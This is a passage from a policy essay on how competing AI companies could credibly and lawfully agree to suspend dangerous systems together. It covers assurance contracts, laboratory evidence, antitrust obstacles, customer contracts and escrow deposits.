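The theorems show which outcomes are possible, but don't predict which one will happen. It is still stable for both firms to keep running their systems, since neither gains by making a commitment if the other won't. Some of the other stable outcomes favor one firm. For example, a lottery could give A a two-ninths chance of running alone and otherwise make both firms stop. A would expect about 1.6 a month, and B would expect −2, which is no more than it gets with no deal.

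AI companies and governments would also fail to meet several of the assumptions:

- **The promise acts by itself.** A program does what its text says. A company's board can rewrite its policy, as Anthropic's did in February, and a government can withdraw from a treaty.
- **The other side can see it.** A company can publish its policy, but not a private understanding among its directors that they will drop it under pressure. Kalai and colleagues note that economists disagree about whether unobserved commitments change behaviour at all.
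- **The two texts match.** Tennenholtz's program would treat a rival's text with one extra comma as a refusal. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such equilibria "very brittle". They study programs that run the other program to find out what it does, so that two programs that act alike get the same treatment. Nobody can run a rival's board in advance to see how it will vote.
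- **Everyone knows what everyone wants.** If B privately put the harm from each system at 4 instead of 6, it would get 2 a month with both systems running and would prefer that to a joint stop. A might never find out why B kept raising objections. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* points out that earlier work had neglected private information, and proves a similar theorem for players who can also promise to reveal what they know if the other side does.

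Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their devices are "mathematical constructs" and may not be natural in real life. They think the closest real equivalent is an ordinary contract that the parties have discussed first. The parties need to talk because buyer and seller have to pick the same contract out of many possible ones. Kalai and colleagues add that this works where binding contracts are legal. AI companies can't assume that a binding contract between competitors would be legal.

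### Paying people to sign

People may not sign a conditional commitment even when signing is safe. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, explains why with the example of a town that must build a dike six feet high before a river floods. A townsman gains 900 if he helps and the others do too, and 950 if they build it without him. If he turns up and the others don't, he wastes effort worth 100. He therefore has two separate reasons to stay at home: the fear of wasting his effort and the temptation to let others do the work.

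An assurance contract deals with the fear of wasted work. The mayor announces that work on the dike will start only if enough people come to the town hall, so nobody works on a dike that won't hold. Requiring everyone to come also removes the temptation to leave the work to others, because the dike won't be built if anyone stays away. A conditional suspension pledge that takes effect only if every party signs is an assurance contract of this kind.

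But the townspeople may still all stay at home, because if each expects the others not to come, even the walk to the town hall is wasted effort. For an AI company, the equivalent of the walk would be legal fees, nervous investors, and customers who have just learned that the product they rely on might be suspended. If signing lowers a firm's payoff by only 0.1 a month in the two-firm example, then when A expects B to refuse, A gets −2.1 by signing and −2 by not signing.

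Tabarrok added a payment to remove this result. In a dominant assurance contract, a sponsor pays everyone who signed if too few sign for the contract to take effect. Suppose the sponsor offers each firm 1. A gets −2 by refusing, whatever B does. By signing, A gets −1.1 if B refuses and −0.1 if B signs. Signing is therefore better for A whatever it expects of B, and the same holds for B, so both sign and the sponsor pays nothing.

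The scheme is elegant, but it has weaknesses that would matter here. Signing is the best choice in every case only if the contract needs everyone. If two signatures out of three are enough, a company that expects the other two to sign still does best by staying out. The sponsor also has to guess what the deal is worth to each party. In one of Tabarrok's examples, a large group's private valuations are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, and a sponsor who sets the most profitable terms succeeds only half the time. And a company that is sure some rival will refuse can sign without any intention of stopping, then collect the payment. With AI companies the payment would have to be large to matter to them, and nobody has offered to fund it. (It works in the opposite direction to a forfeitable deposit, which a party loses for breaking a pledge already in force.)

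### Conditional promises in the laboratory

Economists have tested most of these designs on paid volunteers. In *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) compared the clearing rule with ordinary voluntary giving. People gave significantly more under the clearing rule, and whenever a group settled on an outcome, no member could have done better without another doing worse.

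In the experiment described in Reischmann's earlier working paper, 195 people, mainly students, played 20 rounds in groups of five. In each round, a player had 10 points and could keep them or give them all to a common project. Every gift earned each of the five members 6 points, so the giver lost 4 points and the group as a whole gained 20. In some groups, players could only choose whether to give. In others, they could say how many other givers they required, and a computer applied the rule.

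In the last ten rounds, players who could set a condition gave 93 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for those who could not. Reischmann also ran a harder version in which each player had a one-in-five chance of getting nothing from the project. Players knew whether they would benefit, but not whether the others would. Among players who benefited, the figures were 81 and 53 per cent.

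These large differences took time to appear. The two kinds of group gave at similar rates in the early rounds, and the gap opened as ordinary giving declined and players who could set conditions learned what to ask for. AI companies would not have ten rounds of suspensions to learn from. In the harder version, giving under the clearing rule also fell sharply at the very end. Some players tried to free-ride on groups that had been cooperating, and when more than one player in a group did this, cooperation usually collapsed completely.

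The evidence on paying people to sign comes mostly from fundraising. In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) gave groups of ten students two minutes to pledge a total of 300 experimental dollars to a project. Each student knew only what the project was worth to them, which was between 20 and 100. Every project was worth more to the group than it cost, and the average one was worth 600, twice its cost. If the total fell short, students got their pledges back and, in some versions, a bonus of 20 per cent of what they had pledged.

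| | Projects funded | Average shortfall when a project failed | Average pledged by half-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 43.5% | 86 | 164 |
| Bonus on all pledges | 60.5% | 29 | 165 |
| Bonus on first-minute pledges only | 67.0% | 50 | 234 |

Without a bonus, more than half of these worthwhile projects failed, even though a pledge to a failed project cost nothing. Students who saw little early support tended to hold back. When every pledge earned a bonus, many students waited until the last seconds, and some groups just missed the target. Rewarding only early pledges cost less, and Cason and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in success rates between the two bonus schemes. This is some reason to reward the first companies to sign a suspension pledge, though a third of the projects failed even with the early bonus.

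A newer experiment by the same three economists is closer to AI companies' situation. Several owners had to agree to sell before a project could go ahead, and an owner who held out could earn more than those who sold. According to Tabarrok's post *Breaking Ground* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), a bonus for those who agreed raised sales by 35 per cent in the second half of the sessions. Groups reached the required number of sellers nearly twice as often.

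### How many must join, and what they promise

A pledge needs a threshold, and the parties may want to choose it themselves. McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, analyse groups that first vote on how many members a coalition needs. Each player then decides whether to join. In theory, players who care only about their own earnings choose the efficient number and the coalition forms.

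In the laboratory, groups did well when the efficient coalition included every player. When it included only some, groups often deliberately blocked coalitions that would have been profitable for their members, as McEvoy reported in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements*. This may be because people prefer no deal to one that lets others free-ride. A company asked to switch off its product while a rival profits might feel the same, even if it would gain from stopping. In the three-firm example it wouldn't gain, so a pledge among the leading developers probably has to include all of them.

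Cooperation can also depend on what the parties negotiate about. *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) reports an experiment in which groups of four people in unequal positions negotiated a binding contract on how much each would contribute to a common good. They negotiated anonymously through a computer network, and the instructions never mentioned the climate, according to *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*. Some groups negotiated individual commitments, as governments did for the Paris Agreement. Some negotiated a complex common commitment, as in the Kyoto Protocol, and others negotiated a single minimum that applied to everyone. The single minimum produced substantially more cooperation than either of the other two approaches.

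In *An International Carbon-Price Commitment Promotes Cooperation*, Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft argue that a common commitment makes "I will if you will" agreements easier. When each party names its own figure, a generous offer binds only that party, but when all of them negotiate one figure, a party that argues for a higher one is also asking for more from everyone else. A single test score for every company's systems, as in the repaired pledge between A and B, would have the same advantage. But the same rule would cost some companies far more than others, and those companies might want compensation.

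### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Fear of a common disaster can make people cooperate without a contract, but mainly when they know how much effort it takes to avoid it. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had groups play a game in which everyone lost heavily if the group's joint effort fell below a threshold. When players knew the threshold, cooperation was virtually assured, even if they didn't know how bad the disaster would be. When they didn't know how much effort the threshold required, the game became a prisoner's dilemma and cooperation broke down.

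Suppose ten companies will each lose 100 in a disaster unless they switch off a total of 50 systems, and each system costs its owner 1 to switch off. Nine companies have switched off five each, for a total of 45. The tenth can save 100 by spending 5, so it does. Now suppose the number of systems that must be switched off is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 200. Switching off the tenth company's five systems raises the chance of avoiding the disaster by only 5 in 200, or 2.5 per cent. That is worth 2.5 to the company but still costs 5, so it keeps them on. The other nine can reason the same way.

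If the range ran only from 1 to 100, the benefit of suspending the last five systems would exactly equal the loss. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, by Barrett and Dannenberg, predicted a dividing line of this kind and tested it. Behaviour changed sharply around the line, and collective action succeeded when the uncertainty was small but failed when it was large. Measuring the danger more precisely might therefore help a pledge more than improving its wording, if it reduces the uncertainty to below the line.

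AI companies probably face the kind of uncertainty that makes cooperation hard. They don't know how much capability is too much, and they don't agree on the odds that any given level is dangerous. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that uncertainty hurt cooperation most when players didn't even know how likely each possible threshold was. Groups did better when members signalled early that they would contribute and shared the burden fairly. An agreed test score would give AI companies a definite line, but a company that privately thinks the danger starts well above that score would be no more afraid of crossing it than before, so the pledge would still need enforcement.

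### From students to companies

These volunteers had little to lose. Reischmann's earned €11.55 on average and Cason's $26.25, while an AI company might be giving up billions of dollars. The economist John List argues in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) that enthusiasm for studies in natural settings is not a reason to reject lab experiments. An experimenter studying pledges in a lab can change one rule, such as adding a clearing agent, and keep everything else the same, which nobody can do with the events of autumn 2026.

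The group sizes were at least realistic, since four, five or ten players is about the number of companies or governments that would have to agree on a suspension. The ranking of the rules may therefore carry over better than the percentages. It is reasonable to expect a common commitment to work better than separate offers among companies too, but there is no good reason to expect 93 per cent of them to stop.

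The experiments differ most from the AI industry in enforcement. In Reischmann's experiment the computer took a player's points as soon as the condition was met, and in Schmidt and Ockenfels's the contract was binding. No player could claim to have contributed while secretly keeping the points, as a company could claim to have suspended a model while its engineers went on using it. The experiments therefore test whether people will make binding commitments, and provide little evidence about whether they would keep commitments they could break.

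Companies and states also differ from students in ways that could help. They can negotiate for months, hire lawyers to find the loopholes, and expect to deal with one another for years. But a chief executive answers to shareholders and a president to voters, while a student who gives away 10 points answers to nobody. Either leader may also have left office before the trigger occurs.

### The popular vote compact

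Some American states have made a conditional promise about presidential elections, where the stakes are much higher than in laboratory experiments. In the US, 538 electors choose the president, and nearly every state gives all its electors to the candidate who wins that state. Members of the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact promise to give theirs to the candidate with the most votes nationwide, but only once the members together hold a majority of the electors, which is 270.

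Joining the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact doesn't change how a state casts its electoral votes until the members together hold 270. This made it easy to join, and other states followed after Maryland did so in 2007. By the spring of 2024 the compact had 17 states and the District of Columbia, with 209 electors, but it was still 61 short and had not affected any election. Every member had voted for the Democratic candidate in 2020. A promise that takes effect only when enough others join quickly attracts those who already want to act, but it gives others no new reason to sign, and the compact can't reach 270 without some of them.

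The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact is better drafted than most AI pledges. States must pass it "in substantially the same form", so small differences in wording don't prevent it from taking effect. In Tennenholtz's model, by contrast, programs cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, and a single extra comma would prevent cooperation. States may leave the compact, but a withdrawal in the last six months of a president's term takes effect only after the next president has qualified for office. A state therefore can't watch the campaign and drop out when its preferred candidate seems likely to lose. A suspension pledge could similarly let companies withdraw at any time except between the event that triggers a suspension and the restart of their systems.

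The threshold is harder to copy. Once the members have 270 electors, they decide the election whatever the other states do, so not every state has to join. AI companies have no equivalent threshold, because even if companies with 80 per cent of the market switched off their systems, the rest could keep running dangerous ones and take on the customers.

### The researchers' walkout

The employees' draft pledge in *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (May 2026) applies the same idea to people instead of companies. Researchers would stop advancing AI capabilities for some months once enough colleagues at every leading lab had signed. They could take holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or keep working but only on safety. The author took the idea partly from biologists who agreed to halt their own research on "mirror life", artificial organisms built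 from mirror-image molecules, because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe.

The plan starts with a survey of whether researchers would sign any version of the pledge. If they would, a secure website would collect signatures under real names and keep the names secret until the condition was met. Until then, it would publish the number of signatures at each lab without naming the labs. The author thinks this tally would be useful even if the walkout never happened, because it would show how many researchers were willing to make a personal sacrifice to slow the race.

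Secrecy is meant to make signing safe, but the author has not fully solved how to check that a signatory works at a lab without alerting the employer. There is probably no risk-free way to verify a work email address. This is a serious defect in an assurance contract, because a researcher whose name leaked could lose their job over a walkout that never took place. Signing is therefore risky even when the pledge fails, and no sponsor offers a bonus to outweigh that risk.

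If the walkout did take place, the consequences for participants would be more serious. Some researchers couldn't afford months without pay. Foreign staff on American work visas such as the H-1B who lost their jobs would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. About two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States were educated abroad, though many of them now have permanent residence or citizenship. Staff at Chinese labs might face punishment beyond dismissal.

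The condition is demanding because the pledge needs the same minimum from each of seven labs, provisionally OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The least willing lab therefore decides the outcome. A thousand signatures at Anthropic would not trigger the pledge if DeepSeek's staff didn't sign. The proposal raises the question of whether a version without the Chinese labs would be worth having. An alternative survey, suggested by Reischmann's rule, could ask each researcher for the smallest group he or she would join. The organisers could then work out whether any walkout would satisfy everyone in it.

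Visible tallies could also discourage people from signing if the early numbers are low. In the crowdfunding experiment, projects without a bonus usually failed if they started slowly, and a website showing three signatures at one lab and none at another might put off the next person. The organisers could reduce this risk by gathering promises privately and opening the site only once they had a respectable number.

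One reader replied that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, in which case a walkout would barely slow it. The reader also estimated that the less trustworthy labs were only two to five months behind the leader, so a one-year pause would need xAI's staff as well. The author answered that most people still think the labs need their researchers, but agreed that researchers' chance to make a major difference "may be closing".

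## Whether competitors may lawfully agree to switch off

An agreement between rivals to stop selling their products is very close to a cartel. A cartel's members usually agree to sell less so that they can charge more. AI companies that suspend their systems together also give customers less than competition would, although they earn nothing from a system that is off. A joint rollback is more like a typical cartel, because every company keeps charging for an older, weaker model and customers can't find a better one elsewhere.

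### The American rule

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without hearing any justification. Price-fixing is one of these, and an agreement to limit output usually is too.

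Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause in development as an output restriction. A joint suspension of deployed systems fits that description even better, because the companies would be withdrawing products that people already buy.

A Section 1 violation can be a crime, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If four companies suspended their chatbots for a month and a court found that 50 million subscribers each lost $20, the $1 billion loss would become $3 billion in damages. The plaintiffs could collect all of it from one company, which would have no federal right to make the other three contribute.

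Courts have been unsympathetic to safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and an industry can't escape the Sherman Act by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people who are not parties to any transaction. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, so the difference is mostly scale.

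Safety standards are more likely to survive an antitrust challenge. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with their own supporters to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used code. The Supreme Court let the plastic manufacturer's claim stand, but accepted that private safety standards can benefit competition if experts set them on the merits and the procedure keeps interested companies from biasing the result. An agreed test score for AI systems would be easier to defend if an independent body set it this way.

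### The European rule and its exemption

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit production or technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete by cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies would be slowing something they considered dangerous, but the case shows the Commission will punish an agreement to hold back technology even when it does not involve prices.

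Under Article 101, unlike the American per se rule, any agreement can in principle qualify for an exemption. The companies must show that the agreement improves production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that each restriction is indispensable, and that substantial competition remains.

The most encouraging precedent is a European Commission decision about washing machines. Manufacturers that accounted for nearly all European sales had agreed to stop making or importing their least energy-efficient models, and the Commission published its approval in 2000. It estimated that the environmental benefit to society was more than seven times the extra cost of the more efficient machines. The manufacturers still competed on price and quality, and customers kept the machines they owned.

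A joint suspension of every leading AI system would probably fail the last condition, because little competition would remain while the systems were off. A rollback would be more likely to meet it if the companies kept competing with their older models. The companies would also have to show that avoiding an accident is the kind of benefit the exemption requires. Since 2004 they have had to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies, and they can be fined up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover if they are wrong.

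Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* suggests a difficult audience for companies whose case is that competition increases the risk.

### Four ways to stop together

Parallel announcements carry the least legal risk. Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, and companies that each decide alone to suspend a product have not made one, even if they act in the same week. If company A announces that it will suspend its system on March 1 whatever happens, company B can copy it fairly safely. The risk comes from making the commitment reciprocal. When A announces that it will stop if B does and B says yes, a court could read the exchange as an offer and an acceptance.

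An offer can create legal risk even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. Its chief executive had told analysts on a public call that the company would raise its prices, but would return to a price war if its only rival didn't cooperate. A conditional pledge is therefore legally riskier than the kind of concession Osgood recommended, which is made on schedule whether or not the rival responds.

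On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini brought a proposed class action in California against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs claim the companies' leaders agreed to slow development when they publicly endorsed the essay on the day it appeared, and that a slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs also cite the *Pacing the Frontier* statement as earlier evidence of coordination. They don't object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

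The suit may fail, because agreeing in public that slowing down would be better is not the same as agreeing to do it. Subscribers who lost their service in a joint suspension would find it much easier to show harm.

**A direct agreement** carries the most risk. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties for defection, also help prove that an agreement exists. Lawyers who remove them to protect the companies may leave a pledge that nobody can rely on.

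**A common auditor** is more defensible if each company signs its own contract with the auditor. Felstead still sees a restraint between rivals, because one company's failed test would stop another company's product. Even with separate contracts, a court could infer an agreement among the companies. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, with all eight names on it, and the Supreme Court inferred an agreement among them from their response. A and B could lower the risk with their repaired wording, under which each suspends only its own systems that score above the mark, so that B's duty would depend on B's result rather than A's. But if A and B chose the mark together, a plaintiff could still argue that this choice was the agreement.

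**A stop requested by government** is safe only if the request is legally binding. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), American oil companies argued that federal officials had known of their scheme to prop up petrol prices, but the Supreme Court ruled that officials' tacit approval gave no immunity. A company that obeys a binding order, as Anthropic did in June 2026, is in a much stronger position because it has made no agreement with its rivals.

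Officials can also apply pressure to one company at a time. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials found capabilities similar to those that had led to restrictions on Anthropic. In Europe, the AI Act lets the Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the Commission ordered several providers to withdraw their models for the same reason, they would stop together without having made an agreement with each other.

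### Getting permission first

American companies could seek protection before they sign anything. The available routes differ mainly in whose lawsuits they prevent.

| Route | What it requires | Protection | Systems already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | A detailed request to the Justice Department about conduct that has not begun | The department states whether it currently intends to sue | Yes, if the companies ask before suspending them |
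| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A government sponsor, a threat to national defence, and approval from the Attorney General | A defence against federal and state antitrust claims | Possibly, but this would be a new use of the law |
| Exemption passed by Congress | A new statute | Whatever the statute provides | Only if the text covers withdrawal as well as development |
| Duty to suspend passed by Congress | A new statute | Companies obey the law instead of agreeing with one another | Yes, if the duty covers deployed systems |

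A business review letter is the easiest to obtain, but it doesn't bind the courts, customers or state attorneys general. Just Security warns that these letters, and the FTC's similar advisory opinions, often take months. They can come faster in an emergency. In 2020, the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer requests about COVID-19 and public health within seven days of receiving the necessary information. Even a week is a long time to leave a dangerous system running, so AI companies would do best to request a letter for a complete draft pledge well before any trigger occurs.

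Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers stronger protection but gives the government more control. The Attorney General must find, after consulting the FTC's chair, that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Officials supervise the meetings, and the protection covers only what the approved agreement allows. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used Section 708 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment, but that agreement was meant to get more goods to people who needed them, while a suspension would withdraw a product. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so the argument for using Section 708 to cover a suspension would be strongest for a model that could attack power or communications networks.

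A third federal law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, probably wouldn't protect an agreement to switch off. The Act reduces the antitrust risk of joint research, and the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, cites it in calling for safe harbours for joint safety testing. However, the Act excludes most agreements about how members market their own products, so companies could use it to study a dangerous capability together but not to take the models that have it off sale.

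Felstead considers a duty to stop the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. Congress has come closer to an antitrust exemption. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill earlier in negotiations. Even a generous exemption would protect companies only from American law.

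### A real obstacle or a convenient excuse?

Those who think the legal risk is real say it already discourages much milder cooperation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models, and Lawfare suggested that fear of regulators may have kept them from including unreleased ones. Anthropic, as quoted by the International Center for Law & Economics, has said that clearer rules would help determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic shared a powerful model with other companies so that they could find flaws in their software. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information* quotes antitrust experts who thought this coalition risked violating Section 1.

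The agencies added to the uncertainty by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They asked for comments on new ones in February 2026, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, responded by asking for safe harbours for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

Sceptics think the companies are using antitrust law as an excuse. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues more mildly that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Altman said that OpenAI could begin without an exemption.

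The two sides are partly talking about different things. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. The sceptics have a good case that safety testing and shared research need no exemption, since companies can probably defend much of this work under the rule of reason. Their case is weaker for a binding agreement to withdraw products, which a careful lawyer would advise against without protection. Antitrust law does not, however, prevent a company from switching off its own dangerous system alone.

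For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption from antitrust law but wanted guidance from the agencies. One thought a standards body could deal with safety concerns under existing law. Another worried that if officials accepted safety as an excuse for less competition, they would soon have to accept other social goals too.

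Officials gave the companies little encouragement. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because regulation keeps out new competitors and the exemption lets existing ones cooperate (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Another senior American official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them. A specific draft pledge would give enforcers a concrete proposal to assess.

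### What the company owes its customers

Permission from an antitrust agency would not release a company from its contracts. Suppliers often promise business customers that a service will be available for a stated share of each month. A promise of 99.9 per cent allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, so a one-week suspension would break it. Many contracts limit the customer's remedy to a credit against future bills and cap the supplier's total liability. A customer with large losses might argue that those limits don't apply to a deliberate shutdown.

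The company also could not easily rely on a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when an event beyond its control prevents performance. A binding government order often qualifies, but a promise to a rival probably doesn't, because the company chose to make it. Section 708 also provides a defence to a contract claim if the breach resulted mainly from carrying out an approved agreement during an emergency, though the company must still do what it can to limit the customer's losses.

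A company could avoid most of these disputes with a contract clause that lets it suspend a model, or replace it with an earlier version, when a named outside body finds that the model has crossed a stated danger threshold. The clause would also set the notice period, guarantee customers access to their data, and make a refund or credit their only remedy. Many software contracts already allow suspension for security threats or legal reasons, but that wording may not cover a dangerous capability that has not yet harmed anyone.

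A clause in customer contracts that lets an AI company suspend its model should depend on a finding about that model and not on whether rivals have suspended theirs. Otherwise the reciprocity condition would appear in thousands of contracts, where an antitrust plaintiff could easily find it. Customers that build products on the model would need matching clauses in their own customer contracts, or they would bear the loss from a suspension themselves.

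Existing contracts would take time to change. If a company's contracts last three years and expire at an even rate, only a third would contain the new clause after one year. Monthly consumer subscriptions are easier to change, although consumer law may limit the terms a company can impose. A developer that expects to sign a suspension pledge should therefore start adding the clause to its contracts well before signing.

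## Deposits, escrow and outsiders who hold the trigger

Unlike the players in Reischmann's experiment, a company can sign a lawful pledge and then break it. The company can make its promise more credible by handing something valuable to an outsider and agreeing to lose it if its system keeps running.

### From hostages to deposits

Ancient rulers exchanged hostages to make their agreements hold. The economist Thomas Schelling mentions the practice in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a study of bargaining between parties that don't trust each other. He thought people gain from being able to expose themselves to punishment, since otherwise nobody has a reason to rely on their promises. One of his examples is a corporation's legal "right" to be sued, without which it would find it hard to borrow money.

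Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) applied the idea to trade between firms. A supplier may refuse to build a specialised factory for a single customer who could later cancel the order. Building is less risky if the customer provides a hostage, meaning something it would lose by cancelling. In Williamson's dated example, a king who loves two daughters equally should send the less beautiful one as a hostage, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her. A deposit backing a pledge to suspend an AI system should likewise be worth a lot to the company that gives it up and little to whoever holds it.

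### How large the deposit must be

In the two-firm example, A gains 7 by secretly running its system for a month while B's is off. Suppose A has placed a deposit *D* in escrow and loses it with probability *p* if it cheats. As with a fine, A does at least as well by keeping its word if

*pD* ≥ *G*

where *G* is the gain from breach, here 7. If *p* is one half, the deposit must be at least 14.

The probability *p* is the chance that A loses the money if it cheats, which is lower than the chance that inspectors detect the breach. If inspectors detect 70 per cent of breaches and the escrow agent rules against the cheat in 70 per cent of those cases, *p* is 0.49.

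The forfeited money could go to B, the firm that A cheated. B gets −9 when it stops and A doesn't. With an even chance of receiving 14, B would expect −9 + 7 = −2, the same as if nobody had signed, so compensation removes the average loss from trusting A. It also gives B a reason to accuse A falsely. The parties could avoid this by sending the money to a charity, but then B would not be compensated.

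American courts may not enforce a deposit this large. They generally reject contractual penalties far above a reasonable estimate of the harm, and A's breach costs B only 9. To deter cheating, the deposit must exceed the gain from it because cheats sometimes escape, but courts look mainly at the victim's loss. A statute that set the deposit would avoid the problem.

Honest firms can also forfeit deposits by mistake. If *q* is the monthly chance that an honest firm does so, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*D* ≥ *G*. With *p* at one half and *q* at one tenth, the required deposit rises to 17.5, and an honest firm expects to lose 1.75 a month to errors, nearly all of the 2 a month that a joint suspension is worth to it. Once *q* is above one in nine, no deposit can deter cheating and still leave the firms better off than if both had kept running, unless they get the forfeited money back in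 some form.

### What future cooperation adds

A cheat may also lose the rest of the joint suspension, because the other firm will probably restart when it finds out. If the remaining cooperation is worth *V* to the cheat, the condition is

*p*(*D* + *V*) ≥ *G*, or *D* ≥ *G*/*p* − *V*

Each further month of joint suspension is worth 2 to A. With three months left, *V* is 6 and the required deposit falls from 14 to 8. With seven months left, *V* is 14 and A needs no deposit. In the last month, *V* is zero and the full deposit of 14 is required again, so an escrow agent should not return the deposit in instalments during the suspension.

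The parties shouldn't rely too heavily on *V*. B itself loses 2 a month by ending the suspension, so A may expect B to complain and then forgive, whereas an escrow agent loses nothing by taking A's money.

### A deposit for a company of Anthropic's size

Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $5.7 billion a month. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent, which would be about $0.6 billion a month. The adjusted figure leaves out some costs, and Fortune later reported an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter.

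A company that breaks a suspension gains the revenue that returns when it switches its systems back on, minus only the costs that return with it. Profit is a poor measure of this gain because it also subtracts costs that continue during the suspension. The company still has to pay its staff and pay for much of the computing capacity it has reserved. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

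The figures in the table depend on the assumptions that a breach lasts one month and brings back a full month's revenue, that the 11 per cent margin is right, and that future cooperation is worth nothing. They leave out any customers the company would take from rivals, which would raise the figures, and any harm it would suffer from its own system, which would lower them.

| Share of costs that stop during a suspension | Gain from one month's breach | Deposit if *p* = 1/2 | Deposit if *p* = 1/10 |
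|---|---|---|---|
| All | $0.6 billion | $1.2 billion | $6 billion |
| Half | $3.1 billion | $6.3 billion | $31 billion |
| None | $5.7 billion | $11.3 billion | $57 billion |

A company that put its chatbot back on sale would be caught almost at once, so *p*, its chance of losing the deposit, would depend mainly on whether the escrow agent acts. Secret use by the company's own engineers brings in no revenue but is much harder to detect. If a month of secret use were worth $1 billion in faster research and *p* were 1/10, the deposit would have to be $10 billion to deter it. That is nearly as much as the deposit needed to deter the company from restarting its whole business at *p* = 1/2.

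Anthropic could afford most of these sums. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its November share sale, so even $11.3 billion would be less than a tenth of the proceeds. Escrow agents can hold government bonds and pass on the interest, so the company would not be spending the money. A start-up with little cash could buy a guarantee from a bank or insurer, which would then have its own reason to check that the start-up complied.

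The parties should set the deposit as a multiple of recent revenue, not as a fixed sum. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45 per cent over the third quarter. After another quarter of such growth, the $11.3 billion deposit would need to rise to about $16.4 billion.

### What a company could hand over

Cash is the simplest deposit because everyone agrees what it is worth. It is a poor hostage by Williamson's test, since the holder wants it as much as the owner does and may look for an excuse to keep it. Placing the money with an escrow agent who has no claim on it removes most of that danger.

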